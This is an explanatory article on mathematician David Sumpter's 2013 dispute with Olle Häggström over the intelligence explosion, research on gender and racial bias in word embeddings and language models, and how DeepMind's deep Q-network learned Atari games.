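# David Sumpter on bias in word embeddings and the limits of machine learning

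## Sumpter, his book and his 2013 dispute over the intelligence explosion

David Sumpter is a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University in Sweden. He builds mathematical models of how animals and people behave in groups, and writes popular books about what mathematics can and cannot explain. His book *Outnumbered* (2018) is about the algorithms that analyse and influence people online. In the last part, on artificial intelligence, he considered whether algorithms were becoming like us. He concluded that they were still far from it and that people were getting carried away by science fiction. In 2013 he had argued in public with the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström over whether runaway growth in machine intelligence was a fit subject for science.

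Sumpter comes from London, took his doctorate at Manchester and held research posts at Oxford and Cambridge before moving to Sweden, according to the biography in *David Sumpter four way interview* (2016). In Uppsala University's *David Sumpter creates structure in apparent randomness* (2020), he explains that his doctoral work was on how bee colonies organise themselves, and that he later took part in a study which found that applause depends more on group dynamics than on the quality of the performance. His book *Soccermatics* (2016) applied the same thinking to football. In Training Ground Guru's football podcast *David Sumpter*, he says that a fish in a school of tens of thousands watches only two or three neighbours, and that players who know roughly where they stand in the formation can coordinate in much the same way.

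Sumpter's work on glass prawns shows most clearly what he expects of a model. In *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour*, Sumpter, Mann and Perna (2012) describe filming prawns for six minutes in a ring-shaped arena 20 centimetres across. The prawns began by swimming in both directions and tended to end up circling the same way. Several quite different models reproduced that pattern, so matching the group's behaviour did little to show which model was right. The researchers therefore calculated how probable the exact sequence of filmed turns was under each model. The highest-scoring model required prawns to react to others far beyond the reach of their senses. Among the models that scored well, only those in which a prawn remembers earlier encounters allowed for a realistic, short range. Sumpter also co-authored *Multi-scale Inference of Interaction Rules in Animal Groups Using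 Bayesian Model Selection* (Mann, Perna and colleagues, 2013), which made a comparison of this kind and was published seven months before his dispute with Häggström. He used the same statistical reasoning in that dispute.

### The 2018 book

Sumpter divides the eighteen chapters of *Outnumbered* into three parts. "Analysing us" is about what companies can infer from personal data, and includes the claims of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that marketed itself as able to target voters by personality. "Influencing us" covers election forecasts, online recommendations, filter bubbles and fake news. "Becoming us" has five chapters. The first, "Learning to be sexist", is about the prejudices that algorithms learn from human writing. The second is "The only thought between the decimal", and the third, "Kick your ass at 'Space Invaders'", is about neural networks that learn arcade games.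 Sumpter compares AI with bacteria in the fourth, "The bacterial brain", and ends the book with "Back to reality".

Sumpter often builds a model that simulates an algorithm to see what it can do. In his review of *Outnumbered*, Brian Clegg (2018) found the results deflating, since the exercise often revealed how feeble the algorithm was. This method is a good way to check a sales pitch, but it gives less guidance about what a later system might do. Sumpter was more careful on that question than his tone sometimes suggests. In *How I stopped worrying and learned to love algorithms*, an edited excerpt from the book, he recalls telling guests at a party that there had been interesting developments in neural networks but that the possibility of a general AI "remains wide open".

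A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of the pixels in a picture, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time from examples or rewards until the output improves. The trained network may be excellent at one task and useless at another. General intelligence, by contrast, is the ability to learn and perform a wide range of unrelated tasks, as people do. In machines it is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

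An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems build better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design machines better than itself. The philosopher David Thorstad, a later critic, breaks the hypothesis into stages: artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate, and they soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them.

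### A chariot in Mesopotamia

Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, kept hearing from readers of his blog that he took such scenarios too seriously, so he invited a sceptic to write for it. Sumpter's *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (2013) appeared there on 22 October. Sumpter had read *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* by Luke Muehlhauser and looked through some work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, and he admitted that this was not a complete review of the literature. Häggström replied the next day in *No nonsense* (2013). He said he wanted only to show that Sumpter's argument fails, and called himself agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The two continued the discussion in the comments until the end of the week.

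Sumpter begins by conceding that he can find nothing logically wrong with the futurists' arguments. He calls them "nonsense" because they have no connection with observation. He asks the reader to imagine someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time and predicts carriages without horses, tracks across the planet, flying machines and a bomb that can wipe out a city. The neighbours reply that there is a harvest to bring in. Sumpter sides with the neighbours, even though the predictions came true, because a passing chariot was decent evidence for a four-wheeled waggon but none for flying bombers.

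He puts the point in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of data. Call the grand prediction M1, the waggon M2 and the sight of the chariot D. Then

P(M2 | D) / P(M1 | D) = (P(D | M2) / P(D | M1)) × (P(M2) / P(M1))

where P(M | D) is the probability of M given D. The first ratio on the right, the Bayes factor, measures how much better M2 predicts the data than M1 does. For a model with unknown parameters, one averages over all the values they might take, so a model that fits the data for only a few of those values comes out badly. Sumpter holds that M1 falls so far behind M2 on this reckoning that the neighbours may fairly dismiss it.

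The calculation makes sense for prawns, where each model gives a definite probability for every turn, but less sense for the chariot. A chariot would roll past whether or not aircraft followed five thousand years later, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and nearly all the difference between M1 and M2 has to come from the last ratio, that of the prior probabilities. The two predictions also aren't mutually exclusive, since a civilisation that builds aircraft has almost certainly built a four-wheeled waggon along the way. M1 can therefore hardly be more probable than M2, but there is no basis in the story for estimating how much less probable it is.

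Häggström attacks the same point using a modern example from the post. Sumpter had listed some "more probable" models of the future, among them a person-sized robot that can walk for two minutes without falling over in a small gust of wind. Häggström agrees that an intelligence explosion is far harder to bring about than such a robot, but denies that it must be far less probable. He offers his own running as a counterexample. He had started the Gothenburg half marathon 16 times and finished it 16 times. Completing the 21,097.5 metres is many times harder than completing the first 500, yet he put his chances at about 0.97 for the full distance and 0.995 for the first 500 metres.

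One reader, Anders M., thought the example weak because a half marathon is roughly the same 500 metres repeated 42 times. He suggested rocketry instead. In 1919 the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard could barely make a rocket fly straight, and someone might have concluded that a flight to the moon was extremely improbable. Fifty years later people went, because engineers build on the work of earlier engineers. Anders M. claimed only that nobody in 1919 could have known whether a moon landing was likely.

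Sumpter replied that Häggström had misread him and that he had never meant that an intelligence explosion was very unlikely. He does write in the post that he does not know whether it is "true or not", but the misreading was natural because so much of the post is about low probabilities. In the comments, Sumpter distinguishes a hypothesis from a model, by which he means an understanding of a process that lets one assign a probability to the hypothesis. There is a good model for Häggström's running, tested on him and many other people. For an intelligence explosion, Sumpter did not know whether to start with bio-engineering, the growth of computing power, or the programs that had learned to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Each choice would introduce parameters that nobody could estimate, and only some of the resulting models would predict an explosion.

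This is a better argument than the one in the post, and the half marathon example does not rebut it. But if nobody has a usable model, nobody can say that the probability is low, and Sumpter loses his Bayesian case for the word "nonsense". Häggström had made a similar remark in a footnote, that forecasting technology is extraordinarily difficult but the difficulty of estimating a probability does not make it small.

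### What counts as data

The other half of the post is about what makes a claim about the future scientific. Sumpter requires scientists to make a model, draw predictions from it, test them against data and revise the model. He does not mind whether they call themselves Bayesians, frequentists or followers of Karl Popper, so long as they keep to "the loop of reasoning coupled with observation". He thinks making models alone cannot answer remote questions on which there are no data. He cites Hutter, who hoped to derive the properties of a general AI from the right formalism, and Muehlhauser, who in Sumpter's telling inferred a turning point in the history of the Earth from a few flaws in human reasoning and the strengths of computers. Sumpter says this sort of speculation is not science, though it has its place, much as *The Matrix* and tarot readings do.

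Häggström accepts the requirement and argues that research on the intelligence explosion can meet it. He names three kinds of relevant data: the exponential growth in hardware performance known as Moore's law, the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once, and what psychologists have learned about biases in human thinking. None of these implies an explosion by itself. He answers the objection that nobody can test a claim about the year 2100 today by pointing to climate science, where researchers deduce long-range projections from things they can measure now, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. He admits that climate science stands on incomparably firmer ground.

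The comparison is a good argument against the idea that a claim must be directly testable now to be scientific, and Sumpter did not defend that idea in the comments. He said that he and Häggström agreed on the point, and that he used "nonsense" for anything below a certain threshold of evidence, the kind a funding committee has to set. But Häggström's three kinds of data do not measure the quantity that largely determines the answer, which he himself identifies, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, as the return on cognitive investment. The process dies out if each improvement in machine intelligence leads on average to less than one further improvement of the same size, and runs away if it leads to much more than one. Häggström's data are Moore's law, which is about hardware; the existence of human minds, which shows that matter can think; and the catalogue of human biases, which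 suggests that there is room for something better. Nobody in 2013 had measured the return, whereas climate scientists have measured the greenhouse effect. Sumpter's objection holds here, though only as a remark about the evidence at the time, which later measurements could change.

Sumpter also proposed comparing how much of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* discusses data and how much applies theory, then doing the same with an article on the intelligence explosion. Darwin had sailed round the world for five years and questioned farmers about breeding before he sketched a tree of life. Sumpter added that there were plenty of data on intelligence, from brain scans, genetics, animal behaviour and learning algorithms, and that the futurists made little use of them. The test is a fair criticism of a literature, but it can't show that the literature's conclusion is false, and it is hard to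 reconcile with his description of the question as data-free.

When challenged on why he was so sure that the data were missing, Sumpter replied that the onus was on Häggström to produce them, and recommended talking to researchers at a machine learning conference. He wrote that computer science was in crisis over its lack of progress in this area and its high level of charlatanism. But if slow progress in machine learning counts against taking an intelligence explosion seriously, fast progress must count in favour of it, so observations do bear on the hypothesis after all.

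Häggström also argued from the stakes. He estimated that climate research received at least a thousand times as much money as research on the intelligence explosion, and he thought it sensible to spend a little on the latter when the future of humanity might depend on it. A reader who signed as AlphaCeph put the disagreement more sharply than either professor. He or she argued that scientists distrust grand theorising because in most fields they lose nothing by waiting for the details, but that with a machine more intelligent than people, the details might arrive too late to be of use. Häggström said this was very much to the point. The chariot story doesn't account for this risk, because the Mesopotamians had five thousand years to collect evidence about bombs. The risk is relevant to deciding what to study, but it doesn't make the available models more reliable.

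Sumpter and Häggström agreed to disagree, and both later took firmer positions. Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, listed Sumpter among the critics he would rebut in his book *Here Be Dragons*, and saw a good chance of superintelligence, meaning machines far beyond human general intelligence, before the end of the century. Two years later, in a quarrel with two Gothenburg colleagues, Häggström (2017) argued that neither side should carry the whole burden of proof. Those who think superintelligence by 2100 is out of reach may demand to see one built, but their opponents may equally demand to see the obstacle that rules it out. This criticism largely doesn't apply to Sumpter's position in 2013, when he claimed only that nobody could tell. In November 2018 he went further, saying in Uppsala University's *Algorithms have a level of intelligence just below that of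 a bacterium* (2018) that he was quite sceptical of AI taking over the world within the next century. That is a rough estimate about the distant future, and he had argued in 2013 that nobody had a model on which to base one.

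## How word embeddings learn gender and racial bias

In the same November 2018 interview with Uppsala University, Sumpter said that he had studied how algorithms process language and that one of his students was working on a project which showed they were "incredibly sexist". He explained that when such an algorithm is given the pair *man* and *computer programmer* and asked which word belongs with *woman*, it proposes *housewife* instead of the correct answer, *computer programmer*. Chapter 14 of his book is titled "Learning to be sexist".

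Sumpter blames the training text, and so the people who wrote it. The algorithms learn from news and encyclopaedias in which women have traditionally worked in the home, and he thinks they then take our prejudices further. In a December 2018 lecture, described in Uppsala University's *Full house at London alumni meeting focusing on algorithms* (2018), he said that algorithms learn from people and not the other way around, though he accepted that their output can influence decisions. A *Publishers Weekly* review of *Outnumbered* took his conclusion to be that the real work is to address human biases.

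### From text to vectors

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. A program learns the vector from the words that appear near that word in text. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours, so they should get similar vectors. *Tea* and *coffee*, for example, both turn up near *cup*, *hot* and *drink*.

Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning of Stanford University published one of the most popular methods, GloVe (short for Global Vectors), in 2014. The program first goes through the text and counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, giving less weight to neighbours that are further apart. This produces an enormous table of counts. The tutorial by GESIS, a German social science institute, shows that the user chooses how many neighbouring words to include and how many numbers each vector should have. The program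 then starts with random vectors and adjusts them, a little at a time, to make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σ f(Xij) × (wi · cj + bi + dj − log Xij)²

Here Xij is the count for words i and j, wi is the vector of word i, and cj is a second vector that represents word j as a neighbour. The dot product wi · cj multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The terms bi and dj allow for some words being common everywhere, and f keeps very rare and very frequent pairs from having too much influence. After training, the program adds each word's two vectors together.

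The program learns from which words appear near each other, without being given their meanings. If writers put *nurse* near *she* more often than overall word frequencies would predict, training increases the dot product of the two words' vectors, just as it does for *tea* and *cup*. The same arithmetic therefore produces both useful and offensive associations.

Training good word vectors takes a lot of text. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* puts the amount at hundreds of gigabytes and recommends downloading vectors that other groups have already trained. This is convenient, but the associations in one popular set of vectors can then end up in many unrelated products.

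### Comparing words by angle

Researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Real embeddings often have 300 numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. Three invented numbers per word are enough to show the method:

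- man = (3, 1, 0)
- woman = (3, −1, 0)
- king = (3, 1, 4)
- queen = (2, −1, 4)

The dot product of *man* and *woman* is 9 − 1 + 0 = 8, and each vector has length √10, so their cosine similarity is 8/10 = 0.8. For *man* and *king* it is 10/(√10 × √26), or about 0.62.

To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program subtracts the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adds the vector for *woman*. The result is (3, −1, 4), and the program looks for the word whose vector points most nearly in that direction. *Queen* scores 0.98, *king* 0.92 and *woman* 0.62, so the program answers *queen*.

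### A test borrowed from psychology

A single comparison is weak evidence of prejudice, since most words have several meanings. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, therefore compared whole groups of words. *Science* published the final version in 2017. They based their method on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers associations from how fast people sort words or pictures into paired categories. For example, people are much quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round.

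Their counterpart, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosine similarity in place of reaction times. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. The association of one target word w is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to those in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

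The WEAT score is the sum of these associations over X minus the sum over Y. To see how easily chance could produce it, the researchers pool the target words, split them into two equal sets in every possible way and work out how often a split gives a higher score. The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

and can't exceed 2. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, whatever the size of the gap. Suppose *John* and *Paul* have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 with career, and *Amy* and *Joan* have −0.04 and −0.08. The averages differ by only 0.14, but the standard deviation is about 0.073, so d is 1.92. If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would be the same.

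Caliskan-Islam and her co-authors applied the test to ready-made GloVe vectors, which represent each of 2.2 million different tokens (roughly, words) with 300 numbers. The vectors were trained on a web crawl containing 840 billion tokens. The researchers took their word lists from the original psychological studies, leaving out names that were too rare in the web text. The table compares some of their results with those of the psychologists.

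| Association | People in the IAT study | IAT effect size | WEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with arts | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
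| Male terms with science, female terms with arts | 83 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

In every row of the table, the associations in the vectors run in the same direction as those in people. The sizes of the effects are harder to compare, because the IAT figures describe variation among people and the WEAT figures describe variation among words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, so the fourth row doesn't show that the vectors are more than twice as sexist as people. The researchers repeated all the tests on vectors from word2vec, a Google system that learns by predicting words from their neighbours, this time trained on Google News. They again found large effects, so the result doesn't depend on one algorithm or one collection of text.

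They also looked at a well-known hiring experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be invited to interview. The same names gave a WEAT effect size of 1.50 for pleasantness. That is suggestive, but the comparison uses closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an employer's decision. Their own paper cites an experiment in which people's IAT scores did not predict how well they cooperated with others.

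### Facts about society

One may object that the vectors are merely accurate. The best evidence for this is in the same paper. For 50 occupations, the researchers found a correlation of 0.90 between each word's association with female terms and the percentage of women in that job in 2015 US labour statistics. An embedding that places *nurse* closer to *woman* than it places *plumber* reflects a real difference in the American workforce. In *The psychobabble behind the 'AI is racist' claim*, Woudhuysen (2017) mocked the news that software could be bigoted, and a table of word counts certainly doesn't hold attitudes towards people.

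This defence works for occupations, but much less well for names such as Jamal, because no census measures how pleasant the people who have them are. Some of the association could still come from real inequality, because the original list of unpleasant words includes *poverty*, *jail* and *sickness*. But the effect size was still 1.28 when the researchers used the names from the hiring experiment with a shorter list, which had none of these words and instead had words such as *nasty*, *awful* and *failure*.

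Applying an average to an individual can be unfair even when the average is accurate. In an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2016), James Zou, who had studied bias in embeddings with a group led by Tolga Bolukbasi of Boston University, imagines a search for "computer programmer" that returns two websites, identical except for the names, John and Mary, and the pronouns. If the search engine relies on biased vectors, it may rank John's page above Mary's. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program that rates the tone of film reviews scores a sentence lower because an actor has an African American name. Both examples are hypothetical and don't measure a working product. But they show why vectors that correlate with labour statistics can still lead to unfair results, since the fact that most programmers are men is no reason to rank a particular woman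 lower.

Algorithms can also influence the text they later learn from, which complicates Sumpter's statement that algorithms learn from people and not the other way around. If an algorithm shows employers a man named John first and they hire him as a programmer, the next collection of text will contain more men who program computers. Bolukbasi's group accepted that people could try to remove the bias from society instead of from the vectors. Gates Cambridge's *Are computer algorithms sexist?* (2016) quotes their reply that machine learning should at least "not be used to inadvertently amplify these biases".

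### The trouble with analogies

Sumpter's example closely resembles the title of the Bolukbasi group's 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* The group searched word2vec vectors trained on Google News for pairs of words that differ in the same way as *she* and *he*. The pairs that Gates Cambridge lists include *sewing* and *carpentry*, *registered nurse* and *physician*, and *nanny* and *chauffeur*. The researchers then paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge which pairs were inappropriate.

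*Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020), by Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot, describes a serious flaw in this kind of evidence. The usual analogy programs never return a word from the question. That is harmless for *king* and *queen*, where the answer ought to be a different word, but it matters for jobs that either sex can do. We can extend the earlier example with two more invented vectors, *programmer* = (2, 1, −4) and *homemaker* = (2, −2, −2). Subtracting *man* from *programmer* and adding *woman* gives (2, −1, −4). The closest word is *programmer* itself, at 0.90, but a program that excludes the words in the question returns *homemaker*, which is second at 0.88.

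When Nissim and her co-authors allowed the program to return words from the question, it often repeated the occupation it had been given, which explains their subtitle, "Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor". A program that is barred from returning those words can never give the answer that Sumpter called correct, no matter how fair its training text is.

The arithmetic is also misleading in another way. If we change the middle number of *programmer* from 1 to 0, so that it is equally similar to *man* and *woman*, *homemaker* beats *programmer* outright, 0.94 to 0.91, because adding *woman* and subtracting *man* pushes any word in the female direction. So the analogy can look sexist even when the word for the job has no gender bias. Nissim and her co-authors concluded that analogies are a poor way to detect bias, not that embeddings are free of it. The WEAT avoids this problem because it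 compares every word in its sets without excluding any. Sumpter was right that embeddings are biased, but the analogy he used to show it is unreliable.

### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi's group also proposed a remedy, which they called hard debiasing. They take pairs such as *she* and *he* or *woman* and *man*, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the single direction that best captures these differences. Call it g and give it length 1. For every word that ought to be neutral, they then remove the part of its vector that lies along g:

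w′ = w − (w · g) g

The method preserves the difference between words that are gendered by definition, such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*, but places both at the same distance from each neutral word.

In the invented example, *man* minus *woman* is (0, 2, 0), so g is (0, 1, 0). Removing the g component turns *programmer* from (2, 1, −4) into (2, 0, −4). Its similarity was 0.48 to *man* and 0.35 to *woman*, and is now 0.42 to both. The Mechanical Turk workers who judged the new analogies for Bolukbasi's group found much less bias.

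In a 2019 paper whose title begins *Lipstick on a Pig*, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that such methods hide the bias without removing it. Once the gender direction is gone, *nurse* may be no closer to *woman* than to *man*, but it is still close to other stereotypically female words. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) explain in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, that Gonen and Goldberg showed this by training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell from the supposedly debiased vectors which gender each word had originally leaned towards. On vectors from a different method, which confines gender to a few of the numbers during training, the classifier was right 96.53% of the time.

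Dwyer and colleagues tested hard debiasing on six widely available embeddings. They removed a direction for gender and then others for age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background. A simple classifier could still recover the original gender lean of GloVe vectors with 92% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was above 77% for every embedding and every characteristic. These results strongly support Gonen and Goldberg. The classifier succeeded because most of the information lay outside the removed directions. In five of the six embeddings, no bias direction accounted for more than 40% of the variation between the word pairs that defined it.

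Their results on analogies look even worse for the method, but are harder to interpret. Across 95 analogies, the number of biased answers rose in every embedding, from 17 to 33 in GloVe and from 4 to 29 in SBERT, a system designed for whole sentences. But the number hardly changed for gender, the bias Bolukbasi's group had set out to correct, going from 15 to 14. Much of the rise elsewhere seems to come from damage to the vectors. One debiased embedding returned *unemployed* for ten of the fifteen analogies about rich and poor, and another returned *uncle* for every analogy about men and women. Removing six directions in succession from the same vectors is a harsher treatment than Bolukbasi's group had tested.

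The pilot study also exposed a weakness in the WEAT. Dwyer and colleagues found no significant association of men with work and women with family in any of the six embeddings, including the word2vec vectors in which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found a strong one. The earlier researchers had used first names, while Dwyer and colleagues used words such as *he*, *she*, *man* and *woman*. They suspect that this explains the difference, and they consider it a flaw in the test, because there is no objective list of words for a concept and a WEAT result therefore applies only to the words tested. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also found significant effects for science and mathematics using words like *he* and *she*, so gender bias in embeddings isn't limited to first names.

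### Language models that pass the obvious tests

Word embeddings are cheap and easy to run, so companies still use them, often to find relevant documents for a chatbot. The chatbots run on language models, neural networks trained to predict text, which also turn words into vectors. Developers give these models further training to stop them from making prejudiced statements. Outsiders usually can't inspect the vectors inside a commercial model, so it is difficult to test whether this training has removed the underlying associations.

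Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths found a way around this in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (*PNAS*, 2025). They adapted the IAT into a written task in which the model has to put one of two names, typical of different social groups, beside each word in a list. In a second test, the model has to choose between two people for different roles, since psychologists have found that comparing candidates reveals more bias than rating each one separately. The researchers looked for 21 stereotypes concerning race, gender, religion and health in eight models trained to follow human values. They found widespread bias in both tests, although the models appeared unbiased on standard explicit tests.

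Forcing a model to choose between two names may exaggerate the problem, much as the exclusion rule does for analogies, because the model can't answer "either". But a model with no stereotypes would still spread its choices evenly, and these models consistently favoured the stereotyped pairing. Dwyer and colleagues cite a different kind of evidence for bias, from research reported by *Nature* in 2024, in which chatbots responded more negatively to questions in African American Vernacular English than to the same kind of questions in standard American English. The eight models in the *PNAS* study were from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so its figures can't be applied to the models of late 2026. Researchers can repeat both tests on those newer models, since the tests require only the models' answers.

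## What game-playing neural networks could and could not do

Word embeddings and language models learn from what people have written. In the years before Sumpter's book, the London company DeepMind became known for neural networks that learned by playing arcade games for points, without human examples. The title of chapter 16, "Kick your ass at 'Space Invaders'", refers to one of those games.

In Uppsala University's *Will AI take over the world?* (2018), about a symposium held that September, Sumpter answers no. He says AI methods are much the same as when he was a student, and he finds it hard to believe that they will change in the foreseeable future. In the published excerpt from his book, he argues that people who understand how algorithms work today can more easily judge which future scenarios are realistic. DeepMind's Atari player is a good test of that claim, because how it works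 explains both its successes and its failures.

### From pixels to actions

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Lecture slides from Virginia Tech show it as a loop in which the program observes the state of its surroundings, receives a reward (possibly zero), and takes an action that changes the state. In an Atari game the state is the picture on the screen and the reward is any change in the score.

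DeepMind named its system the deep Q-network, or DQN. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, compare it with a person who sits down to play *Breakout*, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The person learns quickly because he or she already knows how balls bounce. The DQN had only the pixels, the controls and the score. It worked like this:

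1. The program shrinks the screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacks the four latest pictures, since a single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving.
2. The network turns these pixels into one number for each possible action, such as left, right or fire. This number, the Q-value, is a prediction of the future score if the program takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards.
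3. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes picks one at random to try moves it would otherwise neglect.
4. It stores the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen in a memory of the latest million steps.
5. It draws 32 of these stored steps at random and adjusts the network's weights so that its predictions fit them better.

The adjustment comes from Q-learning, a method that the British computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. In its original form, as Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains, the program keeps a table with a Q-value for every action in every state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

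Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in the new state. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the entry.

Suppose the program is playing *Space Invaders* and the Q-value of firing is 5.0. It fires, hits an alien and receives a reward of 1. In the new state the best action has a Q-value of 6.0. If γ is 0.99, the first two terms in the brackets come to 1 + 0.99 × 6.0 = 6.94, which is 1.94 more than the program had predicted. With α at 0.1, the entry for firing in the original state rises by 0.194 to 5.194. The program can make this update before the game ends because it uses its own estimate of the rewards that will follow.

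No table could hold every possible Atari screen, so DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network, which can give similar predictions for similar screens. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the square of the difference in the brackets, instead of overwriting an entry. Successive screens are nearly identical, so a network that learned from them in order would keep fitting itself to the last few seconds of play. Training on old steps drawn at random prevents this. Each change to the weights also changes the estimate of what follows, so the value the network is trained to match keeps changing. The DQN therefore takes that estimate from a second copy of the network, which DeepMind updated only at intervals. KDnuggets' *Deepmind’s Gaming Streak* (2020) calls this copy the target network.

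Sumpter's remark about old methods fairly describes these parts. Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, points out that the program TD-Gammon had used a neural network to reach superhuman backgammon about twenty years earlier. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto told Quanta Magazine (2018) that the leading game programs were "almost a blast from the past", with more computation. But TD-Gammon never did so well at chess or Go, whereas the DQN learned dozens of games. The combined parts could do things they hadn't done separately, so a method's age doesn't reliably predict what it will achieve.

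### Forty-nine games and one human tester

DeepMind presented an early version in 2013. Mind Hacks' *Pwned by a self learning AI* (2015) reports that it used the same network design and settings for seven games and beat an expert human player at three of them. It lost to the human at *Space Invaders*, averaging 581 points to the human's 3,690.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver and colleagues (2015) tested an improved version on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They trained a new network for each game on the equivalent of about 38 days of play. For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played some 20 rounds. Because points mean different things in different games, the researchers placed the DQN on a scale where random button-pressing is 0% and the tester is 100%:

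normalised score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

The table gives the average scores for six of the games.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Video Pinball* | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| *Space Invaders* | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| *Seaquest* | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
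| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

News reports made the results sound a little better than they were. In *HAL wins*, Borenstein (2015) reported that the program did better than humans in 29 of the 49 games and was 26 times better at video pinball. But the 29 are all the games in which the DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's level, and it scored below the tester in six of them. At pinball it scored about two and a half times as many points as the tester. The much larger figure compares their margins over random play, and the tester's margin was very small.

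The successes were still remarkable for a program that began without knowing what a ball was. Walsh writes that after 600 rounds of *Breakout*, the DQN found the best strategy, digging a tunnel through the side of the wall and letting the ball bounce around behind it. Borenstein reports that in *Seaquest*, a submarine game, it came up with a strategy its makers had never considered. However, it reached only about a quarter of the tester's level in that game.

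### Why *Montezuma's Revenge* was so hard

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player explores an underground temple. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross a gap by rope, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key. None of the earlier steps scores anything. A person sees the key and guesses that it is worth having, but the DQN, which at first pressed buttons at random, almost never reached it.

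The update rule shows why this prevents learning. If the program has never received a reward and its predictions are all close to zero, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, so it can play for weeks without finding any reason to prefer one action to another. Random play is unlikely to reach a reward. In the worst case, where only one of the joystick's 18 actions is right at each of ten steps, it would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real game is easier than that, but the odds still shrink with every extra step.

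Even when the program finds a distant reward, discounting greatly reduces its value. The DQN chose an action about 15 times a second, so a reward half a minute away is 450 steps off. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces that reward to 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1%, of its original value. The program also learns about the reward slowly, because each update carries information back by only one step.

Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, attributes the poor result on *Ms. Pac-Man* to the same difficulty in linking actions with distant consequences. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the player earns points almost constantly by eating dots. DeepMind counted any gain in points as a reward of 1 so that it could use the same settings for every game. A dot worth 10 points therefore brought the same reward as a ghost worth 200 or more, and the program gained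 little by setting up the chases that produce high scores.

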